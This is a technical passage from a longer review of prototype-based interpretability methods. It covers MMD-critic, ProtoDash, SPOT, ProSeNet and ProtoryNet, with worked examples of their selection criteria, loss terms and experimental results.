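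Greedy search can be slow on large data sets. *ProtoBandit* (2022) points out that MMD-critic and two later methods, ProtoDash and SPOT, must compare candidates with the entire data set at every step. It instead proposes a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that finds good options by sampling.

### How criticisms are chosen

To find cases that the prototypes represent badly, Kim and colleagues use the *witness function*,

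*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *k*(*x*, *xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σⱼ *k*(*x*, *zⱼ*).

This is the average similarity of *x* to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the region around *x*, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. The criticisms are the set *C* of non-prototypes that maximises

Σ |*f*(*x*)| + log det *K*,

where the sum runs over the cases in *C*, and *K* is the table of kernel values between them.

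The logarithm of the determinant keeps the criticisms varied. For two cases with a self-similarity of 1 and a similarity *s* to each other, the determinant is 1 − *s*². When *s* is 0.1, its logarithm is −0.01, which is almost no penalty. When *s* is 0.9, it is −1.66, and for identical cases it is minus infinity. If kernel values lie between 0 and 1, |*f*(*x*)| is at most 1, which is too small to offset the penalty for a close copy of an existing criticism, however badly the prototypes represent that copy.

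In the ten-point example, with two prototypes from the large group, the witness function is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 in the small group and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in the large one. The absolute values are equal, so the first criticism can come from either group, and the determinant then forces the second to come from the other. One criticism therefore reveals the missing group, as intended, but the other looks just like the prototypes. Without the absolute value, the small group would rank first.

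The witness function gives larger values to clusters with too few or too many prototypes than to a completely isolated case, which gets only *k*\*/*n* because it is similar to nothing but itself. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the criticisms they found among the digits as outliers. If isolated cases do appear among the criticisms, this may be largely due to the determinant, which favours cases that resemble no other criticism.

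One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published report that Kim and colleagues had not compared their criticisms with any existing method for selecting outliers. The objection seems fair, because their classification test measures only the prototypes, and their evidence on criticisms consists of pictures and a small pilot study with people. Among photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These are useful to somebody checking a collection of photographs, but they show little about how the breeds vary.

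### ProtoDash: two prototypes with different weights

The small group had to wait for its prototype only because all prototypes counted equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let each prototype have its own weight, which must not be negative. They maximise

*l*(*w*) = Σⱼ *wⱼμⱼ* − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼ k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*),

where *μⱼ* is the average similarity of prototype *j* to the data. With all weights equal to 1/*m*, this is half of *J*.

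ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest *gradient*, the rate at which the score would rise if that candidate's weight grew from zero:

*gⱼ* = *μⱼ* − Σᵢ *wᵢ k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*).

It then recalculates the weights of all the chosen prototypes. The gradient is the witness function with weights added and the absolute value removed, so each new prototype is the case that the current list most under-represents. In MMD-critic, such a case would be a strong candidate for a criticism.

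The ten-point example takes two steps:

1. With no prototypes yet, the gradient is 0.8 in the large group and 0.2 in the small one. ProtoDash picks a large-group case, and the best weight for it is 0.8.
2. The gradient in the large group is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a second case from there would add nothing. In the small group it is still 0.2. ProtoDash picks a small-group case and gives it a weight of 0.2.

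The discrepancy is now zero. Equal weights needed five prototypes for this.

The reader has fewer examples to look at but also has to take in a weight for each one. A reader who ignores the weights sees one case from each group and may conclude that the groups are equally common. Two cases from the large group would give a better idea of the proportions.

In the example, the weights equal the groups' shares of the data, but in general they depend on which other prototypes are selected. If cases in different groups had a similarity of 0.5, a single prototype from the large group would get a weight of 0.9, and adding one from the small group would lower that weight to 0.8, even though the data hadn't changed. The weights also don't have to sum to 1. For both reasons, a doctor can't conclude from a weight of 0.3 that 30% of patients resemble the one on the screen.

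Allowing unequal weights also removes the severe condition on similarities. Gurumoorthy and colleagues require only that the kernel be symmetric and positive definite, which the Gaussian kernel is if no two cases are identical. Their score is *weakly submodular*, meaning that a case can become more valuable as the list grows, but only to a limited extent. They prove that ProtoDash reaches at least

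1 − exp(−3*c*γ/4*C*)

of the best score. Here γ is the submodularity ratio, which measures that limit, and not the γ of the Gaussian kernel. The constants *c* and *C* bound how sharply the score curves as the weights change, and near-duplicates in the data make *c* small. If the data contain two cases with a similarity of 0.99, *c* is at most 0.01 and *C* at least 1.99, and the guarantee can't exceed 0.4% of the best score. Real data sets often contain such pairs, so this guarantee doesn't promise much either.

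ProtoDash's shortcut seems to lose very little in practice. Gurumoorthy and colleagues compared it with ProtoGreedy, a slower version that works out the best weights for every candidate before choosing one, and found their performance virtually indistinguishable. In one experiment they drew prototypes from a fixed collection of handwritten digits to represent a second collection, which they gradually changed from a balanced sample to a single digit. As that digit became more common, ProtoDash chose more examples of it and gave them more weight.

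They suggest that the least-weighted examples can serve as criticisms. In the ten-point example, this would make the small-group case both a prototype and a criticism. When both kinds of example appear in one list, a low weight may mean that the case is rare, or only that it resembles another prototype on the list.

### SPOT: sending every case to a prototype

*Optimal transport* measures the difference between two distributions by the effort of turning one into the other, where moving an amount over a distance costs the amount times the distance. Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, look for the *k* prototypes to which one can move the data most cheaply. As the weights of the prototypes are free, the cheapest plan sends each case to its most similar prototype, and the problem becomes

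maximise Σⱼ *qⱼ* × (similarity of case *j* to its most similar prototype),

where *qⱼ* is the share of case *j* in the data, normally 1/*n*. The weight of a prototype is the total share of the cases that go to it.

For the ten points, choosing two prototypes from the large group gives a score of 0.8, because the two cases in the small group have no similar prototype. Choosing one from each group gives a score of 1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. SPOT therefore selects the same pair as ProtoDash, but its weights are easier to explain, since 0.2 means that two of the ten cases are closest to the small group's prototype.

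Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra show that SPOT reduces to K-medoids with weights attached when the prototypes come from the data set they summarise. SPOT is more general because it can also take prototypes from one data set to represent another. Its score is monotone and submodular for any choice of distance, so the 63% guarantee for greedy search holds without further conditions. However, the guarantee applies to similarity, which SPOT defines as a constant minus the distance. If the constant is 10 and the best possible average distance is 1, the best score is 9 and the guarantee ensures a score of about 5.7. The average distance could therefore be 4.3, more than four times the optimum.

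The main experiments measured how accurately the nearest-prototype rule classified images as the number of prototypes grew. The greedy version of SPOT was more accurate than MMD-critic and ProtoDash at every number tested, on two collections of handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs. It remained more accurate when one randomly chosen class made up half the data. On ImageNet it took 55 seconds, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. Adding ten prototypes at a time cut this to 5.7 seconds, with a marginal loss of accuracy at 110 prototypes.

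This is good evidence for SPOT as a way to choose examples for a classifier. But the test favours SPOT as a measure of how well the methods summarise data, because the nearest-prototype rule doesn't use weights and a method scores well if it has some prototype near every case. If the two groups in the ten-point example were classes, MMD-critic's pair would classify eight cases correctly and SPOT's pair all ten, even though MMD-critic's pair matches the proportions better when weights aren't used.

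Another test used prototypes from one source of pictures, such as an online shop, to classify pictures from another, such as a webcam. Over twelve combinations of sources, SPOT averaged 86.3% accuracy and MMD-critic 73.0%. SPOT also shifts its prototypes towards the new source. Adding this step to MMD-critic raised its average to 77.4%, so the shift explains about a third of SPOT's lead, and better prototypes presumably explain the rest.

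### Prototypes less varied than criticisms

Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, measured the diversity of prototypes and criticisms directly. A *random forest* is a classifier that combines many decision trees, and two cases count as similar if they often end up in the same final branch. Yampolsky and colleagues chose prototypes by K-medoids or by looking for dense regions. For the criticisms they took the cases with the highest witness values, without the absolute value. Their diversity score is the average distance between examples of the same type. These are the scores with K-medoids prototypes:

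| Data set | Prototypes | Criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.99 | 3.94 |
| Blood alcohol | 1.11 | 3.16 |
| German credit | 0.99 | 4.09 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1.00 | 3.53 |

The prototypes from dense regions were also less diverse than their criticisms on all four data sets. On a fifth data set, of 4,002 investment funds, prototypes and criticisms were almost equally diverse (1.50 and 1.49).

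The general direction is expected, since prototypes lie in the middle of groups and criticisms often lie at their edges. Yampolsky and colleagues count low diversity among prototypes as a merit, because it means the prototypes capture common features. But the sizes of the differences are hard to interpret. For the funds, the distance is one minus a similarity that lies between 0 and 1, so an average distance of 1.5 is impossible and the score must use some other scale. The researchers also tuned the number of prototypes for accuracy, so it varied. For the 4s and 9s the best number was two, one for each digit, so their diversity is just the distance between them. Finally, these prototypes did not come from MMD-critic, so the result doesn't show what its redundancy penalty achieves.

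Recent work has added other measures of variety, though mostly not to compare these three methods. *Alike Parts* (2026) aims for prototypes that differ in which features matter most, so two near neighbours could both be worth showing if the model relied on age for one patient and blood pressure for the other. Karolczak and Stefanowski write that formal measures of how well prototypes cover the data are still at an early stage and that few researchers use them. They criticise the scoring system in *From Confusion to Clarity* for putting the ability to tell classes apart before coverage.

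A more telling comparison comes from the particle physics paper *Machine Learning insights on the Z3 3HDM with Dark Matter* (2026), which looks at how to choose starting points for a search through the possible settings of a physical model. Random starting points mostly led the search back to regions that already held many solutions, the same bias towards common cases that affects MMD-critic's short lists. The physicists therefore compare each selection with random selections of the same size. Their coverage ratio divides the *fill distance* of the random selections by that of the method, so a value below 1 means the method did worse than random selection. The fill distance is usually the same as the covering radius in core-set selection.

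By this standard, MMD-critic's pair in the ten-point example covers the data worse than two cases picked at random would on average. If the groups lie a distance of 1 apart and cases within a group coincide, a pair has a fill distance of 1 when both cases come from the same group and 0 otherwise. Of the 45 possible pairs, 29 come from a single group, so the average fill distance of a random pair is 29/45, or 0.64. MMD-critic's pair comes from the large group and has a fill distance of 1, which gives it a coverage ratio of 0.64.

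## ProSeNet: simplicity, diversity and sparsity in one training objective

MMD-critic, ProtoDash and SPOT choose prototypes using a similarity measure that the user supplies. ProSeNet, the model by Ming and colleagues that classified the pizza review, learns its similarity measure and its prototypes together. If a review lies far from every prototype, training can either move a prototype towards the review or change the encoder so that the review moves towards a prototype.

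Ming and colleagues wanted prototypes that were simple, diverse and sparsely used, and they designed one training procedure for all three. Its loss has a term that encourages diversity and a sparsity penalty that applies to something slightly different from what they wanted, but no term for simplicity.

The model handles sequences, such as the words of a review, the fault codes a car has logged, the amino acids of a protein or the voltages of a heartbeat. The engineering company Bosch applied for a patent on the model, naming Xu, Ren and Ming (2020) as the inventors. The granted version, *System and method for interpretable sequence and time-series data modeling* (2023), repeats the formulas and lists many of the settings.

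### From a sequence to a prediction

The encoder is a *recurrent neural network*, which reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a vector after each element. The vector after the last element represents the whole sequence, so a review of five words and one of 25 both become vectors of the same length. The model also stores *k* prototype vectors in the same space. It then makes a prediction in four steps:

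1. It measures the distance *dᵢ* between the input's vector and each prototype *i*.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, *aᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*²).
3. For each class *c*, it computes the total *z*(*c*) = Σᵢ *w*(*c*, *i*) × *aᵢ*, where *w*(*c*, *i*) is the weight of prototype *i* for that class.
4. It converts the totals into probabilities.

For the pizza review, the total for "negative" was about 1.78. Ming and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so resemblance to a prototype can raise a class's total but never lower it.

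Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an earlier, similar classifier for images in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, with two differences that affect the length of an explanation. Their network multiplies the weights by the squared distances themselves, and the weights can be positive or negative. On handwritten digits, the prototype that looked like an 8 got a weight of −20.45 for the class 8, and one that looked like a 6 got −11.12 for the class 6. If a new image has a squared distance of 0.1 from this 6 and 1 from the 8, these two weights contribute about −1.1 to the score for 6 and −20.5 to the score for 8. The network classifies the image as a 6 mostly because it lies far from the prototypes of the other digits.

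This is reasoning by elimination, and every decision needs all 15 prototypes. A reader who sees only the nearest ones gets a sensible comparison but misses most of the calculation. One prototype looked like a 2 but had its most negative weights for 7 and 8, so distance from it counted against 2, 7 and 8.

In ProSeNet, a prototype at distance 3 has a similarity of about 0.0001 and hardly affects any total. This makes a short list of similar prototypes a plausible explanation of the decision.

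The formula for the totals seems to be incomplete for one experiment, though. Ming and colleagues also predicted which of 92 fault codes a car would log in future. Several faults can occur together, so the model applied a *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), to each total *z*, which gives every fault its own probability. If no weight or similarity is negative, every total is at least 0 and every probability is at least 0.5. But in one example the predicted risk of a fuel-system fault was 0.17, which requires a total of about −1.6. The car model presumably had either some negative weights or a constant offset for each fault. An offset would affect the decision but would not appear in any list of prototypes.

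### The loss, term by term

Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × evidence + λ₃ × diversity + λ₄ × total weight.

The prediction loss is *cross-entropy*, essentially the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model gives the pizza review's correct label, "negative", a probability of 86%, so the loss is about 0.15.

The clustering term adds up, over all training sequences *x* with encodings *r*(*x*), the squared distance to the nearest prototype:

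clustering = Σₓ minᵢ ‖*r*(*x*) − *pᵢ*‖².

The evidence term does the reverse and adds up, over all prototypes, the squared distance to the nearest training sequence:

evidence = Σᵢ minₓ ‖*pᵢ* − *r*(*x*)‖².

Both terms come from Li and colleagues, who used averages where Ming and colleagues use sums. They tested the terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, with a network that had eleven prototypes and sorted the pictures into eleven viewing angles. When they removed the evidence term, the prototypes no longer looked like real pictures. When they removed only the clustering term, the prototypes failed to represent the full range of inputs, and some of them looked alike. Rewarding coverage therefore also brought some diversity, although this was judged by eye. The complete network labelled 93.5% of the 154 test pictures correctly, one picture fewer than a network without the interpretable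 parts (94.2%).

The clustering term is the part of ProSeNet's loss that rewards coverage, but coverage means less here than in set cover. Bien and Tibshirani's users choose the distance beforehand, so a covered case resembles its prototype in a way they chose. Training ProSeNet can lower the clustering term by changing the encoder. An encoder that gave every sequence the same vector would reduce the term to zero with a single prototype. The prediction loss prevents this extreme, because such a model couldn't tell the classes apart. But a low clustering term still doesn't show that each review has a prototype a person would find similar.

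The evidence term prepares the prototypes for display. Li and colleagues had used a *decoder*, a second network that turns a prototype vector back into a picture. Ming and colleagues thought a decoder might produce meaningless sequences, so they used *projection* instead. They replace each prototype vector with the encoding of the nearest training sequence every few passes through the training data (every four, for example). If the evidence term is small, projection moves the vectors only a little and should hardly change the predictions.

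Searching all the training sequences for the nearest one at every step would be slow, so both teams allow the search to cover only the current batch. For heartbeats, a batch had 128 of the 87,000 training cases. The nearest case in a batch is usually much farther away than the nearest overall, so the batch search probably pulls prototypes towards regions where cases are common, even when a rare case lies right beside them.

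The diversity term penalises every pair of prototypes that are closer together than a threshold, *d*ₘᵢₙ:

diversity = Σ max(0, *d*ₘᵢₙ − ‖*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*‖)², summed over all pairs.

With a threshold of 1, a pair at distance 0.9 adds 0.01, a pair at distance 0.5 adds 0.25 and an exact duplicate adds 1. Pairs farther apart than the threshold add nothing. MMD-critic averages its redundancy penalty over all pairs, and in the ten-point example it still allowed two identical prototypes. Ming and colleagues added ProSeNet's term to discourage such duplicates, which training tended to produce once the number of prototypes exceeded two or three times the number of classes.

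Even so, the model can end up with duplicate prototypes. Projection moves each prototype to its nearest training sequence separately, so two prototypes with the same nearest sequence become identical. The diversity term also penalizes closeness only in the latent space, where two reviews that a reader would consider interchangeable may be far apart.

The last term is an *L1 penalty*, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. It pushes large and small weights toward zero equally hard, whereas a penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight nears zero. A weight therefore stays above zero only if raising it from zero lowers the rest of the loss at a rate greater than λ₄, the penalty's coefficient.

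These are the settings for three of the experiments:

| Data | Prototypes | λ₁ (clustering) | λ₂ (evidence) | λ₃ (diversity) | λ₄ (total weight) | *d*ₘᵢₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car faults | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Proteins | 200 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Heartbeats | 30 | not given | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |

### Proteins without a reward for coverage

In the protein experiment, the model had to assign proteins to 100 families after training on 58,000 sequences. The clustering term had a weight of zero, so nothing in the loss directly rewarded placing a prototype near every protein.

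The prediction loss still encourages prototypes to be close to cases to some extent. If a protein is at a distance of 3 or more from every prototype, all its similarities are close to zero, and so are its totals unless some weights are enormous. The model then gives each family a probability of about 1%, and the prediction loss is about ln 100, or 4.6. To give the right family a probability of 90% while the other 99 totals stay at zero, the model needs a total of about 6.8. A similarity of 0.85 and a weight of 8 would give this total, and so would a similarity of 0.4 and a weight of 17. The L1 penalty is higher for the larger weight, so it indirectly favours prototypes that are close to their cases.

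This pressure weakens once the model is confident of the right label, whereas the clustering term would keep pulling the protein towards its prototype. Without that term, a model can therefore classify a case correctly using a prototype that isn't very similar to it. The explanation would then show a low similarity beside a high weight.

### Which criteria have a formula

The loss and the projection step treat the criteria as follows:

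| Criterion | How training promotes it | Count it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Not in the loss; a search for shorter sequences during projection | Length |
| Diversity | Direct penalty on pairs closer than *d*ₘᵢₙ | None directly |
| Per-decision sparsity | Not in the loss; follows indirectly from the spacing of prototypes | Local size |
| Weight sparsity | L1 penalty | Global size, if all of a prototype's weights shrink |
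| Coverage | Clustering term, when its factor is above zero | None directly |

Ming and colleagues wanted each decision to rely on few prototypes, but the L1 penalty instead encourages each prototype to support few classes, and it is the same for every input. They justify the penalty differently, saying it helps give each prototype a single meaning that complements the others.

The penalty can reduce the total number of prototypes. Ming and colleagues discard a prototype if its largest weight is less than a tenth of the largest weight in the model. This left 23 of the 30 prototypes in the heartbeat experiment and about 80 of the initial 100 in the restaurant model.

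A useless model can also have highly sparse weights, so the share of zeros alone can't show whether training succeeded. In *TensorFlow-ProSeNet*, an independent reimplementation, rgmyr tried to train the model on heartbeats, which fall into five classes. About 83% of the beats are normal. The prototypes' weights drifted towards a positive number for "normal" and zero for the other four classes, whatever changes rgmyr made to the penalties. Four fifths of the weights are then zero, as in an ideal model where each prototype supports one class, but here every prototype supports the same class. This isn't much evidence against the original model, since rgmyr had already found an error in the reimplementation's diversity term and says that the code still needs debugging.

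### How spacing limits the local size

Per-decision sparsity has to come from the diversity term. Ming and colleagues argue that spreading prototypes out over the latent space makes the list of similarities sparser. The reason is geometric, and we can calculate the size of the effect.

Suppose that *m* prototypes all have a similarity of at least τ to some input. Since similarity is exp(−*d*²), each of them lies within a distance ρ of the input, where ρ² = ln(1/τ). Let *vᵢ* be the position of prototype *i* measured from the input, so that no *vᵢ* is longer than ρ. For any *m* vectors,

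Σ ‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖² (over all pairs) = *m* × Σᵢ ‖*vᵢ*‖² − ‖Σᵢ *vᵢ*‖².

The right-hand side is at most *m*²ρ². There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so if any two prototypes are at least *D* apart, the left-hand side is at least *D*² × *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Therefore (*m* − 1) × *D*²/2 ≤ *m*ρ². Solving for *m* gives

*m* ≤ 1/(1 − 2 ln(1/τ)/*D*²),

as long as the denominator is positive. The two thresholds that Ming and colleagues used lead to these limits:

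| Similarity of at least | Most prototypes, *D* = 1 | Most prototypes, *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | no limit from the formula | 1 |
| 0.3 | no limit from the formula | 2 |
| 0.2 | no limit from the formula | 5 |
| 0.1 | no limit from the formula | no limit from the formula |

At a spacing of 2, only one prototype can have a similarity of 0.5 or more, and at most five can reach 0.2. At a spacing of 1, the formula limits only the number of very close matches.

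The formula stops working when the similarity falls to e^(−*D*²/2), which is 0.61 for a spacing of 1 and 0.135 for a spacing of 2. The change is abrupt. In a space with 100 dimensions, 200 prototypes can surround an input, one on each side along every axis, all with a similarity of 0.135 and no two less than 2 apart. With equal weights, they would together contribute 27 times as much as a single perfect match. A trained model is unlikely to look like this, but spacing alone doesn't rule it out. Spacing limits the number of strong matches, but many weak ones together can still determine the label.

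A prototype's contribution is its similarity times its weight, so a prototype with a similarity of 0.1 and a weight of 10 counts as much as one with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 2.

A simpler rule for two prototypes is that the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from the input. If the best match has a similarity of 0.69, it lies 0.61 from the input. With a spacing of 2, any other prototype must be at least 1.39 from the input, so its similarity can't exceed 0.14. In the pizza example, the second similarity is 0.30, so the two stored reviews are at most 1.71 apart. They can satisfy a spacing of 1 if they lie on roughly opposite sides of the input, but they can't satisfy a spacing of 2.

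The diversity term also doesn't guarantee any spacing between prototypes, because it is only a penalty. With a threshold of 2 and a factor of 0.01, a pair at distance 1.5 adds just 0.0025 to the loss, so training will leave a pair that close if it improves the predictions a little. One explanation in Ming and colleagues' paper lists three prototypes with similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50. No two of these can be more than about 1.45 apart, so a minimum spacing of 2 would rule the explanation out, while a minimum of 1 would just about allow it. The loss therefore sets no firm upper limit on the number of examples behind a decision, which some users may need.

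Ming and colleagues have evidence that the indirect effect is real. They trained two restaurant-review models with 100 prototypes each, one with the diversity term and one without, and plotted each prototype's similarity to a set of test reviews. Without the term, most prototypes had much the same pattern of similarities across the reviews, which suggests near-duplicates. With it, the similarities were much sparser, and different prototypes were similar to different reviews.

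### Shortening the prototypes

Projection onto whole training sequences leaves the irrelevant words in. Ming and colleagues therefore replace it with projection onto a *subsequence*, which one gets by deleting any number of elements and keeping the rest in order. The prototype becomes the encoding of the subsequence whose encoding is nearest to the prototype vector:

*pᵢ* ← *r*(*s*), where *s* minimises ‖*r*(*s*) − *pᵢ*‖ over all subsequences of the training data.

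A review of 25 words has 2²⁵ subsequences, or about 34 million, so checking them all is impractical. Ming and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps only the *w* best candidates at each stage. In the car experiment *w* was 3. The search works as follows:

1. Find the *w* complete training sequences nearest to the prototype vector.
2. Form every sequence that one can get by deleting one element from one of these candidates.
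3. Encode the shortened sequences, measure their distances from the prototype vector and keep the *w* nearest.
4. Repeat until no deletion brings an improvement or nothing is left to delete, then return the nearest sequence found.

With *w* at 3 and reviews of 25 words, this means encoding fewer than 1,000 shortened versions per prototype after the first step. However, the search only shortens the few complete sequences that were nearest to the prototype at the start, so it can't find a short phrase that matches the prototype perfectly if the whole review containing it lies far from the prototype.

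Both the formula and the search rank candidates by distance alone, with no penalty for length. The text below the formula in the patent defines a symbol for the effective length of a subsequence, but the formula doesn't contain it. The symbol may be left over from a version that accounted for length.

An imaginary example shows the difference that a length penalty would make. Suppose the nearest complete review is "good food but really the worst service", and the candidates have these distances from the prototype vector:

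| Candidate | Words | Distance | Distance + 0.1 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but really the worst service | 7 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| good food but the worst service | 6 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| good food but worst service | 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| good food worst service | 4 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| good food | 2 | 1.90 | 2.10 |

Ranking by distance selects the five-word version. A penalty of 0.1 per word would select the four-word version, which is still closer to the prototype vector than the complete review is. Without the penalty, a word is removed only if removing it brings the encoding closer to the prototype vector, so a word that doesn't affect the encoding can stay.

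Ranking by distance protects the meaning of a prototype, at least as the encoder represents it. A good sentiment encoder should place "good food" far from "good food but worst service", so the search would reject cutting the longer phrase down to the shorter one. A strong length penalty could override this. The method has no such penalty, which makes it cautious, and that caution has some merit.

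One advantage of projection is that each prototype is a sequence that really occurred, and shortening weakens this advantage. Shortening can delete words from anywhere in a review, so the remaining words may form a phrase that no customer wrote.

It is also not entirely clear whether the shortening is part of training or only a tool for interpreting the finished model. rgmyr finds the paper ambiguous on this and thinks the second is more likely. The formula suggests that shortening changes the model either way, because it replaces the prototype vector with the encoding of the shortened text. Ming and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without shortening, which would be pointless if it affected only the display.

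ProSeNet also lets users shorten prototypes by hand. They can add, rewrite or delete prototypes, for example by entering "food is good" as a typical positive review. Further training then adjusts the encoder but keeps the wording of the prototypes fixed. After each update, the model encodes the prototype texts again and skips projection, so it can't replace the user's short phrase with a longer one. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (Hong, Wang and Baek, 2020) avoids long prototypes in another way, by comparing a text one sentence at a time.

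### What shortening and spacing did to accuracy

The search shortened the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words (25%) on the restaurant reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids (52%) on the proteins. Ming and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on either data set, so a good part of each sequence was unnecessary for the prediction.

A model with 80 prototypes of 15 words each still contains about 1,200 words, compared with about 1,600 before shortening. The prototypes are also short partly because Ming and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 25 words, after user studies indicated that people find shorter sentences easier to read and compare. The proteins are a better test of the search, and their shortened prototypes still had about 131 elements on average. Biologists may well find such a sequence useful, since it can indicate which stretches characterise a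 family, but it isn't short enough for the working-memory argument.

Shortening prototypes was less relevant for some data. The cars' fault logs averaged only 2.31 events, so there was little to delete. For heartbeats, Ming and colleagues skipped the search and used whole beats as prototypes.

Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy on the proteins at every number of prototypes tested. On the reviews, the term helped when there were many prototypes. Diversity and accuracy therefore didn't conflict in these experiments. The term likely helps because duplicates waste capacity. If 20 out of 100 prototypes are copies of others, the model effectively has 80. This would also explain why the term mattered less on the reviews with few prototypes, since fewer duplicates arise then.

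Comparing models with and without the penalty shows that some spacing helps, but not how far apart prototypes should be. A larger threshold could eventually prevent the model from placing two prototypes in a region that requires both. For example, two groups of reviews with opposite labels may lie close together in the latent space, and the diversity term penalizes close prototypes regardless of their labels.

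### Choosing the number of prototypes

The loss does not penalise additional prototypes, so the user has to set *k*. Ming and colleagues trained a series of models with different values of *k*. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then flattened, at about 40 prototypes for the reviews and 100 for the proteins, or one per protein family. The reviews needed far more prototypes per class, whether the model had two classes or five, presumably because customers can praise or criticise a restaurant in many ways.

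The ProSeNet paper recommends starting with a small number of prototypes *k*, such as one per class, and increasing it until the gain in accuracy falls below a threshold. Bien and Tibshirani's greedy algorithm similarly stops when the next prototype no longer improves coverage by more than the penalty for adding it. But in set cover the user can add a prototype and leave the others unchanged, whereas ProSeNet has to be retrained for each value of *k*, and all its prototypes can change. Accuracy also varies somewhat between training runs, so if the threshold were smaller than this variation, the stopping point would depend largely on chance.

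Ming and colleagues present the rule as a compromise between accuracy and interpretability, arguing that a large set of prototypes is harder to understand and to tell apart. But the rule uses only accuracy to find the point beyond which more prototypes hardly help the model, and a reader may struggle to keep track of them well before that. They also didn't always stop at that point. The protein model in their main experiment had 200 prototypes, twice the number at which accuracy levelled off, and the restaurant model started with 100 and kept about 80.

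## Sentences and fragments as prototypes: later models for text and signals

ProSeNet compares each review as a whole, and Ming and colleagues tested it on restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words. A longer review may praise the food, complain about the wait and end undecided. A stored review would need a similar mixture to resemble it as a whole, and the reader would have to work out which parts of the two correspond. Several later models therefore compare smaller units.

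### A review as a path through prototypes

ProtoryNet, the model by Hong and colleagues that compares a text one sentence at a time, makes a prediction in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. The model measures the distance *d* from the sentence to every prototype and converts it into a similarity, exp(−*d*/10).
3. It keeps only the similarity to the nearest prototype, the sentence's *active prototype*, and sets the others to zero.
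4. An LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, reads the results in the order of the sentences and outputs the label.

Each prototype also gets a sentiment score, which is the model's output when that prototype is the entire input. A score near 1 is positive and one near 0 is negative. For one restaurant review, the explanation looks like this:

| What the sentence says | Active prototype | Score |
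|---|---|---|
| The customer used to love the place | "I love this place" | 0.97 |
| The service was terrible | "Food was terrible" | 0.01 |
| The woman was slow and put her finger in the food | A complaint that staff brought the food late and left without asking for payment | 0.03 |
| The customer won't return | "I won't be going back" | 0.01 |

A reader can see where the review turns negative, which a single similarity score for the whole text would not show. But the first match omits the words "used to", and a complaint about service is matched to one about food. These errors do no harm here because the other sentences make the verdict clear.

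A decision can't use more prototypes than the text has sentences. When Hong and colleagues removed this limit by letting every prototype contribute to every sentence, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on their six collections of reviews.

The last step is harder to follow than ProSeNet's weighted sum, because nobody can do the LSTM's calculation by hand. Hong and colleagues tried replacing the LSTM with simpler models that use the sentiment scores. On IMDB film reviews, averaging the scores was 60.2% accurate, a decision tree was 83.6% accurate, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores, was 85.9% accurate. The LSTM was 91.4% accurate.

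They conclude that the order of the sentences matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate order. The tree and the regression also received the scores in order, for up to ten sentences, but only the LSTM's input included which prototype each sentence had matched and how closely. That information could account for much of the gap. Either way, the model doesn't calculate with the curve of sentiment scores that the reader sees.

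### Two penalties for sentence prototypes

ProtoryNet's training loss is

total loss = prediction loss + α × diversity + β × prototypicality.

The diversity term depends only on *d*ₘᵢₙ, the distance between the two closest prototypes:

diversity = σ(η(δ − *d*ₘᵢₙ)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, δ is the desired minimum distance and η sets how abruptly the penalty changes around it. Hong and colleagues set both δ and η to 1. The penalty is then 0.73 for duplicates, 0.50 at a distance of 1, 0.27 at 2 and 0.12 at 3. They intended it to switch off once the prototypes are far enough apart, but at the threshold it is still about two thirds as large as for duplicates. A larger η would make the threshold sharper.

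ProSeNet penalises every pair of prototypes that are too close together. In ProtoryNet, the penalty for twenty pairs of duplicate prototypes is no larger than for one pair, so training has to separate the pairs one after another.

The prototypicality term is the average distance from a sentence to its nearest prototype:

prototypicality = (1/*M*) Σ minₖ *d*(sentence, prototype *k*), summed over all *M* sentences.

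This rewards coverage and is almost the quantity that K-medoids minimises, except that the prototypes can lie anywhere in the latent space. Hong and colleagues use K-medoids to choose the prototypes' starting positions, and every ten passes through the data they project each prototype onto the nearest real sentence.

One version trains the encoder along with the prototypes, as in ProSeNet, and the other freezes the encoder and trains only the prototypes. As one would expect, the version with the trainable encoder performed well with few prototypes, while the frozen one needed more.

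With β at 0.0001, an average distance of 1 adds only 0.0001 to the loss. On hotel reviews, Hong and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high when they set α and β to zero or made them much larger, and was best at small positive values. This suggests that the penalties don't hurt predictions, but accuracy doesn't measure whether they made the prototypes more varied or more typical.

### From 200 prototypes to about 15

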